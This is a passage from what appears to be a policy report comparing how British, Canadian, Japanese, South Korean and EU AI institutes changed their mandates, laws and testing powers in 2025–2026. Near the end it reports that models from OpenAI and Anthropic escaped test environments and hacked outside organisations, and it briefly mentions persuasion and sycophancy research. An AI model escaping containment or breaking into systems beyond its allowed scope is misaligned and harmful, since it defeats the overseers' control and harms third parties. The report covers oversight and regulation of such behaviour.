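The institute's research on persuasion is harder to fit under the word "security". In a study published in *Science*, it measured the political attitudes of more than 76,000 participants before and after conversations with AI models. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training aimed at persuasion had a greater effect than size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a separate, more reassuring experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as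 much as people who searched the internet.

Other work had even less to do with hostile actors. A survey of 2,028 people in Britain found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. By July 2025 the AI Security Institute had a new Societal Resilience team, whose concerns included chatbots that had influenced young people toward self-harm. The Trends Report covers these subjects in a chapter called "Societal impacts", the phrase that had disappeared from the website in February. In 2026 researchers studied sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

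The criminal misuse team expanded the AI Security Institute's work. Its researchers ask models for help with crimes such as embezzlement and grade how useful the answers are. The team took some time to build, and in July 2025 the institute was still advertising for someone to lead this work. It has since published a way to measure how much models can help with complex fraud and cybercrime.

Kyle's promise therefore held for most of the research. It did not hold for bias, which the institute had been supposed to study, or for crime, where it took on more work. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), who became director later in 2025, wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which the new name reflected. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the team had "always" had these priorities.

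### The agreement with Anthropic

The government announced the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) alongside the institute's new name. A new Sovereign AI unit in the government produced the agreement. In it, Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to explore how AI could help people find public information and services, and to look for opportunities in science, supply chains and support for start-ups. Only one part concerns the institute, which is to continue its existing research with Anthropic on capabilities and security risks. The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and leaves later purchasing decisions open.

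Kyle's old department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers. The department that runs the institute was now relying on a company whose models the institute tests. Beaumont wrote that the government had similar agreements with OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere, and that all of them included commitments to work with the institute. Such agreements may encourage developers to keep granting voluntary access, but they also give the department a reason to avoid disputes with those developers.

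### Objections from several sides

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military and national security uses of frontier AI. She argued that these models have security weaknesses of their own and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate such risks, but feared that superficial checks, carried out in the name of security, would clear systems before they were ready. To prevent this, she called for independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

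Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the loss of work on bias. In *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he told The Independent that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with such harms, and he pointed to past scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Kyle partly answered him in his letter ten days later by naming the department's other programmes. But a scheme that supports remedies for bias does not replace a government team that can test unreleased models for it.

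In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy worried that the institute would neglect accidents. It argued that "security" usually implies an attacker, and that an institute that studied only misuse would be like an aviation inspector who checked the pilot but ignored the aircraft. Later research on control and alignment has largely answered this objection. The Center for Data Innovation complained that too little had changed, and wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" to promote the use of AI.

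The government replied to critics that the new name described work already under way. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its launch, said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". In a comment quoted by Transformer, he added that the institute still took seriously the problem of keeping control of "AGI-like systems", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His defence holds if "security" includes dangers from the AI itself, which is how both Hogarth and Kyle used the word.

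Mando Rachovitsa, a specialist in human rights law at the University of Nottingham, argued in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) that Britain had aligned itself with American priorities and was helping to erase the vocabulary and expertise of AI safety. She is right about the website and about bias. But her claim that the institute now studied only security risks does not fit the research agenda published six months earlier, which had sections on societal resilience and human influence. The vocabulary also remained in use, and in June 2026 the institute published a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

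### Evidence of American influence

Several commentators thought the new name was meant to appeal to Washington. Transformer described the change as primarily an attempt to "suck up to Trump", although it welcomed a return to focusing on catastrophic risks without the argument over bias. Meyer thought Britain appeared to be aligning itself with the new administration. Neither cited an official who said so. Axios mentioned Vance's remark in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" alongside the news, but did not report any American request for the change.

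Official documents are good evidence of what a minister ordered and the reasons he gave, but much weaker evidence of any reasons he kept private. Kyle gave Parliament and the Munich audience three reasons for the change: the name fitted the institute's work, it matched what the public would expect of such a body, and people would not adopt AI unless the government dealt with the risks. None of the four documents mentions American pressure, but a government that had given way to it would be unlikely to say so in a press release.

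Some of the wording seems chosen with an American audience in mind. Kyle praised American companies for leading the way on security risks, and said in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access". The denial about freedom of speech also makes more sense as a response to a complaint about censorship that was common in Washington, and which the US Commerce Secretary repeated when he renamed the American institute that June. Rachovitsa also reported that Britain and the United States had jointly proposed a new name for the network of institutes before December 2025, and that the other members had rejected it. If so, the two governments had discussed what such bodies should be called.

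Other evidence suggests that Kyle was not simply following the American line. Shortly before the speech, he told The Times, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that Britain would pass laws requiring leading developers to submit models for testing before release. He was confident that Trump would not object, which shows that he was thinking about the president's reaction. But he was still planning regulation, which Vance was about to attack in Paris. The plan does not appear in any of the four documents. Kyle's warning about losing control of AI was also unlikely to please an administration that had just dismissed talk of safety.

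The timing does not show whether American policy prompted the change. Vance spoke on 11 February, and the new name was in a signed agreement by the 13th. Two days is very little time to arrange a new team with the Home Office, so the government had probably begun planning before the speech. But American attitudes were well known by then. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, and in 2024 a committee of Congress had approved a bill for a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", which did not have "safety" in its name.

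Insiders have said little about the change. Irving, who joined the institute in 2024 and announced his departure in 2026, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had come to spend most of his time advising teams across the institute, with a focus on catastrophic risk. He thought that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased. He did not mention the change of name or any pressure from the United States, but he had little reason to raise either, since he was leaving on good terms and staying on as an adviser.

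No known document or insider account links the new name to an American request. The commentators' reading does not depend on such evidence, because British ministers could see which word the new administration disliked. In a later technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain, the two governments gave their institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation".

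## Mandates and language in Canada, Japan and South Korea

Canada, Japan and South Korea did not follow Britain in renaming their AI institutes. All three institutes still had "safety" in their names in autumn 2026, but the names alone do not show whether the US reversal affected them. It also matters whether each government changed its institute's tasks, whether politicians began to speak differently, and which partners each country looked for.

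### Canada: less regulation, the same institute

Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, gave his first speech in the post on 10 June 2025, a week after the United States removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. According to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025), he said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and look for ways to benefit economically from AI. He said the United States and China had "no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation", and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone. *Canada's new AI minister says he won't 'over-index' on AI regulation* (Shankar, 2025) quotes him as saying that the country's fight was "not to scare people".

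Solomon openly gave American policy as a reason for his own, which Kyle never did in Britain. But Solomon was talking about legislation. The previous government's bill on privacy and AI, which covered "high-impact" systems, had failed to pass before the 2025 election. Solomon said it was "not gone" but needed another look, and that he would concentrate on privacy and data protection. Neither report of the speech suggests that he planned to rename the institute or change its work.

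Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing note prepared to help Solomon answer questions in Parliament, sets out the government's position on the institute. It is dated September but covers events up to November. Officials wrote that the Paris summit had put more emphasis on adoption and innovation, while Canada and its closest allies still saw the importance of building trust in AI. They did not mention Vance or the US policy change. They called the safety of the most powerful systems "a priority for Canada and its closest partners" and argued that the public would not adopt AI without trusting it. Kyle had made much the same argument to defend the word "security".

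The note also describes how the institute works. A small office in the industry department handles policy and foreign contacts, and the research runs in two streams:

- Researchers propose their own projects through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Ten received short-term "catalyst" grants in June 2025, for work on subjects such as misinformation and models that reflect human values. Two longer projects began that November, one on fake content in the courts and one on AI that works badly for speakers of minority dialects.
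- The government chooses the projects in the other stream, which the National Research Council carries out. It had started 13 of them, including work on deepfake detection, robots, autonomous agents and tests for AI models.

The dialect project is about bias, which the British institute had set aside in February. Canada also worked for the network of AI institutes, leading research on AI-generated content with Australia and contributing tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to an exercise on how models behave in different languages. This work does not suggest that the Canadian institute had changed its focus to suit Washington, although much of it is not closely related to the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

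### Canada's choice of partners

In July 2025 the Canadian institute signed a C$1 million partnership with the UK institute to fund alignment research. The UK institute's new name evidently did not deter the Canadians, and both institutes still considered alignment part of their work. The agreement is only weak evidence that Canada was hedging toward Europe, because Britain was itself trying to stay on good terms with the United States.

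The agreement with Cohere is harder to classify. In the 2025 briefing note, officials presented it as an example of the institute's partnerships with industry on safety research and testing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's later note, *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (2026), describes an agreement, dated 19 August 2025, to explore how Cohere's tools could improve public services and to secure "domestic, sovereign AI capacity". If both notes refer to the same memorandum, as they seem to, its main purpose was probably industrial. Solomon had said in his June speech that the government would "champion our champions", and named Cohere. The Canadian government was promoting Cohere, considering its products for government use and citing it as a partner in safety testing, much as the British government was doing with Anthropic.

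By February 2026 Solomon sounded less impatient with warnings. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that trust, safety and responsibility were the foundations of his coming AI strategy (*Evidence*, 2026). He said the government's job was "not to be cheerleaders or doomsayers". Luc Thériault, an opposition member, asked whether he would support pausing the development of artificial general intelligence. Solomon replied that the government had invested in the institute, which was working with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher known for his warnings about the technology. The institute had become useful to Solomon, who wanted to show that he took extreme risks seriously but did not want to restrict AI companies. The new laws he discussed dealt mainly with privacy, deepfakes and cybersecurity.

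He also used "safety" in a sense that did not appear in the institute's founding documents. Canada was supporting its own data centres and AI companies, he said, "because we believe sovereignty is a form of safety". He wanted Canadians to use Canadian models, "not American ones, not Chinese ones". In this sense, an AI system is safe if a foreign government cannot control it or cut it off, which has little to do with how the model behaves in a test.

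Michael Cooper, a Conservative member of the committee, challenged this policy by pointing out that the government had given Cohere C$240 million for a data centre, and Cohere had turned to an American company, CoreWeave, to build and run it. Solomon did not dispute this, but answered that the investment was in a Canadian company and that it was not his job to tell chief executives how to run their businesses.

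### The June 2026 strategy

Prime Minister Carney launched the new strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. Its six parts cover protection from harm, skills, economic growth, Canadian computing infrastructure, support for Canadian companies, and alliances. Minister Solomon had complained a year earlier of too many warnings, but the day after the launch his department said that the strategy made "security and safety paramount" (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026).

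The strategy gave the institute more money and a clearer role in testing, which officials had left vague in 2024. The institute was to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models, though official descriptions of the evaluations differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada promised "transparent evaluations of AI models", which suggests tests whose methods or results the public can see. Solomon's department wrote of "transparency evaluations", which could also mean checking how open developers are about their models. Either would add to the institute's work, but neither text gives it a legal right to demand a model from a developer.

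The rest of the strategy shows Canada's search for other partners more clearly. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, under which they plan to use common AI models, share digital infrastructure, raise capital and do research together. In June the Canadian government said it would expand the alliance, partly to "reduce strategic dependence on dominant technology ecosystems". It did not name those ecosystems, but the largest one Canada depends on is American.

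The prime minister's office also listed 12 governments with which Canada had signed agreements or joint statements since March 2025. Seven are European: the EU, Britain, Finland, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The others are Australia, India, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates; the United States is not on the list. The three Gulf states suggest that Canada wanted a wider range of partners, not just more European ones. Even so, the alliance with Germany is one of the clearest signs of hedging in the three countries, because the government gave reducing dependence as a reason for it. The alliance concerns computing, procurement and investment more than the testing of frontier models, and would not replace cooperation with American developers on testing.

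### Japan: a new purpose under the old name

Japan's institute uses the English words "AI Safety Institute", spelled out in Japanese characters, as its official Japanese name. A July 2025 briefing from the foreign press centre in Tokyo (FPCJ, 2025) recorded the British and American name changes in a note and continued to describe the Japanese institute as a centre of knowledge about AI safety.

The Japan AI Safety Institute defines AI safety broadly. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the term includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and the risks to society can be physical, psychological or economic. Most of the institute's early work was meant to help companies. It wrote guides to evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), released a free testing tool in September 2025, and advised businesses on data quality and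 on appointing a chief AI officer. In March 2026, it was still planning to start building the facilities it would need to evaluate AI as an independent body.

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The Cabinet Office says on its *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* page that Japan needed the law because it was behind in developing and using AI and many of its people were worried about the risks. The law set up an AI strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and required the government to write an AI Basic Plan. Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice, but it carries no penalties.

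The government holds these powers, not the institute, which opened more than a year before the law. The institute gives technical support for Article 16 investigations, for example into deepfakes or copyright infringement, and gets most of its other tasks from the government's plans. Ministers can therefore rewrite its mandate by cabinet decision, without going back to parliament.

Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. That December, she told the strategy headquarters that "AI will dictate our national power" (Adnkronos, *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*, 2025). She said it was time for the government and private companies to "launch a counteroffensive" in AI. Her cabinet approved the first Basic Plan on 23 December, promising "fundamental" strengthening of the institute, including many more staff.

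Officials had been arguing for expanding Japan's institute by comparing it with others. In a January 2026 plan for strengthening the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, the economy ministry (METI) wrote that the British had built their own evaluation tools and the Americans were acquiring the ability to assess risky models, while Japan's institute was too weak to do its job properly. The institute's own March report describes it as a "virtual organization" that is slow to respond because its members have different rules for handling information. Slides from the Cabinet Office gave Japan's wish to lead the writing of international rules as another reason for expansion.

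The institute's description of its own purpose changed soon afterwards. In July 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute had said that its role was to support public and private efforts to promote the safe and secure use of AI. Its January 2026 slides for a government meeting, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026), used almost the same words and listed three roles: support for the government, a centre for AI safety in Japan, and links with research institutes.

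By May the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, was describing its purpose differently, as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI (slides, *AISIの活動紹介*, 2026). Its three new roles were to help trustworthy AI products spread, to speed up innovation and strengthen Japanese industry through international standards, and to deter events that threaten national security, including harm to people's lives and property.

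This is a bigger change of stated purpose than Britain made when it renamed its institute. Two of the three new roles are largely economic, and the third is about national security. Like US CAISI's, the list combines national security with influence over international standards. But it has no equivalent of the American instruction to resist foreign regulation, and the institute kept its older work on privacy and fairness.

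### The second plan and the proposed penalties

In July 2026 the Japanese government replaced its Basic Plan after only seven months. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) assigns the institute the "proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI" to deter threats to national security. The institute is also to study how good models are at hacking, share information about incidents and weaknesses, and help ministries use its results when they revise their own rules. This last task could matter a great deal, because testing has little effect if no official has to read the results.

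The government had a more immediate reason for this than American policy. It feared that criminals and hostile states would use Anthropic's Claude Mythos and similar models for cyberattacks, and it released the draft in June with those models in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). Takaichi was also in a stronger position to act. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, a law firm analysis, found that the general election had changed the speed of her AI policy more than its direction.

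Under the second plan, Japan wants to exchange views on evaluation and standards with US CAISI and the UK institute, the only two foreign institutes the plan names. But the plan also says that Japan must avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" and calls for "AI Sovereignty", which it says should be open to cooperation with like-minded countries. This is close to the Canadian wording of the previous month, though the Japanese government sought independence mainly through its own chips, data centres and industrial data, and much less through European alliances.

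The institute kept up its contacts in both the United States and Europe. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on methods for evaluating models, on the same day that Takaichi received Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, she thanked him for the cooperation with the institute and said she hoped for more investment in Japan. Institute staff also discussed the technical standards for the EU's AI Act with the Europeans who were writing them. Those discussions were not much of a hedge against US policy, since companies that sell in Europe will need to understand the standards whatever their government thinks of Washington.

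The stronger evidence came in November 2026, when the government began to plan a tougher law. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the draft that officials showed a working group on 11 November. The draft classifies AI systems by capability and risks by type, and would impose new legal duties only where a highly capable system posed specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. Companies that provide such systems would have to take safety measures and report to the government. If they did not, the government could recommend changes, then order the companies to make them, with penalties for refusal.

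The group also had to decide what the institute should do under the new system, which will depend largely on how the law identifies a highly capable model. Officials compared the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations used in training with the 10²⁶ used in California and some other American states. At the group's first meeting, one member said that models would need less computing power in future, so the law should also measure what they can do. If the government accepts this, the institute is the obvious candidate to run the tests.

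Other members were more cautious. Some feared companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. Others said that a law the government could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese firms. The government heard from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three Japanese companies before going further. On 27 November its AI panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The government has not yet submitted the bill to parliament.

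If the bill passes, Japan will move from voluntary cooperation toward the European approach. This would not necessarily defy Washington, since the White House was by then also demanding that AI companies report incidents. Takaichi's language had also broadened. At President Macron's meeting on 9 November, she named both cyberattacks and loss of control as new security problems, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), also from Jiji Press.

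Japan may not have signed the Paris Call that came out of this meeting. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed the final document, though he may have relied on the first list of signatories, which was shorter than the Dutch list.

### South Korea: a place in the law

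South Korea's institute also kept its name, which translates as the AI Safety Research Institute. It has a firmer legal basis than the Canadian and Japanese institutes. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect in January 2026. Article 12 allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute that protects people's lives, health and property from the risks of AI and maintains public trust. The law therefore does not guarantee the institute's future, but it makes a quick change like Britain's more difficult because the word "safety" is in the statute.

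The law's full title refers to both the development of AI and a "foundation of trust", and members of the National Assembly soon tried to shift the balance between these aims in both directions. They introduced nine bills to amend the law between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (An, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, on the Korean news site inews24).

Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and several colleagues proposed the bill closest to the institute's work. They argued that powerful new models had made threats to national security and public safety real, and that the existing law had only general rules for "high-impact" AI. Their bill would let the state designate and manage high-risk models. Members of the Democratic Party proposed limits on what AI agents may do and security checks before public bodies use AI. Other bills would reduce companies' obligations,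 for example by exempting simple photo editing from the duty to label AI-generated material.

Officials would need a way to decide which models were high-risk. The institute already evaluates models, but none of the bills, as An describes them, gives it this job. The bills are better evidence of how Korean politicians talk about AI. Members of both main parties used the language of security, as the British and Americans did, but to argue for more regulation. A parliamentary official told An that the number of bills was natural for such a new law, since problems had begun to appear in practice, and did not mention foreign pressure.

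Japan was the South Korean institute's best-documented new partner in 2026. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (Akinai, 2026) reports that the two countries' institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 researchers and engineers. The Koreans presented their work on model evaluation, including attacks on systems that handle images as well as text. A meeting of this kind gives two institutes with similar problems another partner, but it neither brings South Korea closer to Washington nor protects it from Washington.

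### Causes at home and in Washington

Japan rewrote its AI institute's purpose without changing the name. Its mandate changed more than that of the British institute, which was renamed but kept most of its research. The Canadian institute gained a task and kept its old ones, and the South Korean institute gained a legal basis.

Several of these changes have causes that owe little to the US reversal.

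| Change | Causes at home | Connection with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea gives its institute a legal basis, December 2024 | The National Assembly passes a general law on AI | None: the law came before Trump took office |
| Canada puts its AI bill aside, June 2025 | An election had ended the old bill, and the new minister wanted growth | Solomon cited American and Chinese opposition to regulation |
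| Japan's institute describes a new purpose, by May 2026 | Takaichi's economic and security policy, and the first Basic Plan | Officials used the American and British institutes as examples |
| Canada gives its institute model evaluations, June 2026 | A new AI strategy intended to win public trust | None stated, though the strategy seeks less dependence on foreign technology |
| Japan plans penalties, November 2026 | Article 16 is weak, and cyberattacks are increasing | American developers would be among the main companies affected |

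The timing in Japan is also evidence against explaining the change simply as a result of American pressure. The institute was still using its old description in January 2026, and the wording changed after Takaichi had become prime minister and written a new plan. A change made to please the Trump administration would probably have appeared in the months after Vance's speech or after the Americans renamed their own institute. Takaichi may also have wanted her policy to fit with Washington's, which would have been hard to distinguish from her own aims.

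By the summer of 2026 the US and Japanese governments were also reacting to the same models. Mythos alarmed officials in both countries within a few months, and both governments decided they needed to know what such systems could do before attackers found out. This shared fear could explain their similar policies as easily as one government copying the other.

American influence is clearest in Canada. It gave Solomon a reason not to regulate in 2025 and gave the government a reason to look for other suppliers and allies in 2026. The second reason had little to do with AI safety. At the February hearing, a member of Solomon's own party asked him how Canada would protect its digital sovereignty while negotiating with "an increasingly hostile neighbour to the south". Canada would probably have wanted the alliance with Germany even if the American institute had kept its name.

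## The European Union's AI Office: law in place of voluntary testing

The European Union's AI Act, which the EU AI Office enforces, already contained the kind of penalties that Japan was still drafting in November 2026. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU, wherever the company is based. If a developer refuses a request from the AI Office, the European Commission can fine it.

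The AI Act became law in August 2024, before the US reversal, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. From then until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask developers questions but could not make them answer. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties took effect generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

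### What developers must do

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The developer must explain what the model can and cannot do to companies that build products on it. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the material it used for training. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk".

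That phrase is the Act's term for large-scale harm, to public health or security for example, that the most capable models could cause. In practice, the rules on systemic risk are the rules for frontier models. Article 55 adds four duties for their developers:

- test the model by recognised methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model;
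- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack.

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists the systemic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A British minister could drop bias from the UK institute's subjects with a press release, but the Commission would have to ask the European Parliament and the member states to change the definition of systemic risk.

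### From a request to a fine

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers designed to escalate in sequence.

1. **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission may ask for the documents that developers have to keep, and for anything else it needs to check whether they are complying. The AI Office may talk to the developer first, in what the Act calls a "structured dialogue".
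2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may appoint outside experts and ask for access through an API (a connection through which other software can use the model) or by other means, including source code. It has to give its reasons and a deadline.
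3. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission may tell a developer to comply with the rules, or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has brought to light. It may also have the developer restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access. But Article 101 sets the same maximum for all breaches, so a developer that refuses the Commission access to its model risks as large a fine as one that never assessed the model's dangers. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary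 findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The detailed procedure came into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did. It covers the technical means of access, the choice of experts, confidential information and time limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### Who does the testing

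The Act does not require a licence for new models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in July 2026 that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they go on the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*), but under Article 55 the developer evaluates them. Article 92 does not give the AI Office routine access to each new model before release, which the UK institute and US CAISI try to obtain by agreement. The AI Office has a much stronger claim than they do to access a model it has reason to worry about, but it may still see that model later.

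The AI Office may also struggle to use its powers. Only about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe. In her July remarks, Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's capacity for evaluating models, especially in cybersecurity, and hoped to have it working by 2027. The Commission therefore gained the right to test models before it had all the people and equipment to do so. To fill the gap it wants to use the scientific panel, which has 60 members, and specialised AI safety firms, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

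Member states can also build their own testing bodies. France set up the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, known by its French initials, INESIA, at the end of January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. INESIA coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria, and does not enforce the AI Act. Its name never included the word "safety", so France had nothing to change when the US government turned against the word. But the French *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the name is weak evidence of what the founders intended.

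### Paris, liability and the Code of Practice

The Commission changed its tone in early 2025. At the Paris summit, on the day Vance spoke, von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment and promised to cut red tape. She still defended the AI Act as a single set of rules in place of 27 national ones.

In its work programme for the year, published that same week, the Commission said it planned to withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue for damages, but said it now saw no prospect of agreement on the text. The decision was probably not a response to the speech, since a work programme takes longer to prepare, although the timing invited suspicion. The withdrawal did not change the AI Office's powers, because the directive would have worked through national courts.

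The Commission endorsed the Code of Practice in summer 2025. Outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, had drafted it to show developers how they could meet their duties under the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI signed it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta was the main holdout among leading Western developers.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Meta, which did not sign, has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. American developers therefore had a practical reason to sign, whatever their own government thought of European regulation, so their signatures are better evidence that they expected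 the law to survive than that they liked it.

### What the omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The part on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lawmakers signed on 8 July 2026. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems would have applied. Those rules mainly cover particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and depend little on how capable the underlying model is.

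| Part of the AI Act | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed by 12 months, to August 2028 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | Kept, in force since August 2025 |
| Power to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Kept, starting on 2 August 2026 as planned |
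| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Extended to systems whose maker also developed the model, and to AI in very large online platforms |
| Banned uses of AI | Two added, for a total of ten |

The EU's digital omnibus eased almost nothing for frontier models. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists an expanded enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes. A company like OpenAI, which builds both a model and the chatbot that runs on it, now answers to the AI Office for both.

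### American pressure or European industry?

EU institutions officially attribute the changes to European causes. The European Commission said that consultations throughout 2025 had revealed problems in putting the Act into practice. It had held a public consultation and asked a panel of small and medium-sized companies which rules caused them trouble. The Council of the EU, in *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, listed the AI changes among ten packages to simplify EU law, on subjects from farming to chemicals, that followed a call by EU leaders for simpler laws. The leaders made that call in Budapest in November 2024, two months before Trump took office.

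European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, had also warned that the Act could make Europe less competitive in AI, according to The Decision Magazine. In July 2025 both companies joined other large European firms in an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies would use to comply with the high-risk rules were also late, and the Commission's original proposal tied the new dates to the completion of those standards.

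The United States also put pressure on the EU over its digital laws. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, and Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business. The officials who wrote the omnibus had probably thought about this.

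American pressure seems the weaker explanation for the delay, at least as the main cause. If the Commission had mostly wanted to please Washington, it would probably have postponed the rules for frontier models, which mostly bind American companies. Instead, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which also burden European manufacturers, banks and employers, and began enforcing the frontier rules on time, a few weeks after the tariff threat. American influence is still possible, because American firms also sell high-risk systems and gain from the delay, and a Commission worried about tariffs could enforce the rules leniently without changing the law.

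### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first occasion to enforce the law arose before the powers to do so existed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission confirmed on 31 July that it was in talks with both companies.

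The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen later said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers ran models in environments the models could not escape.

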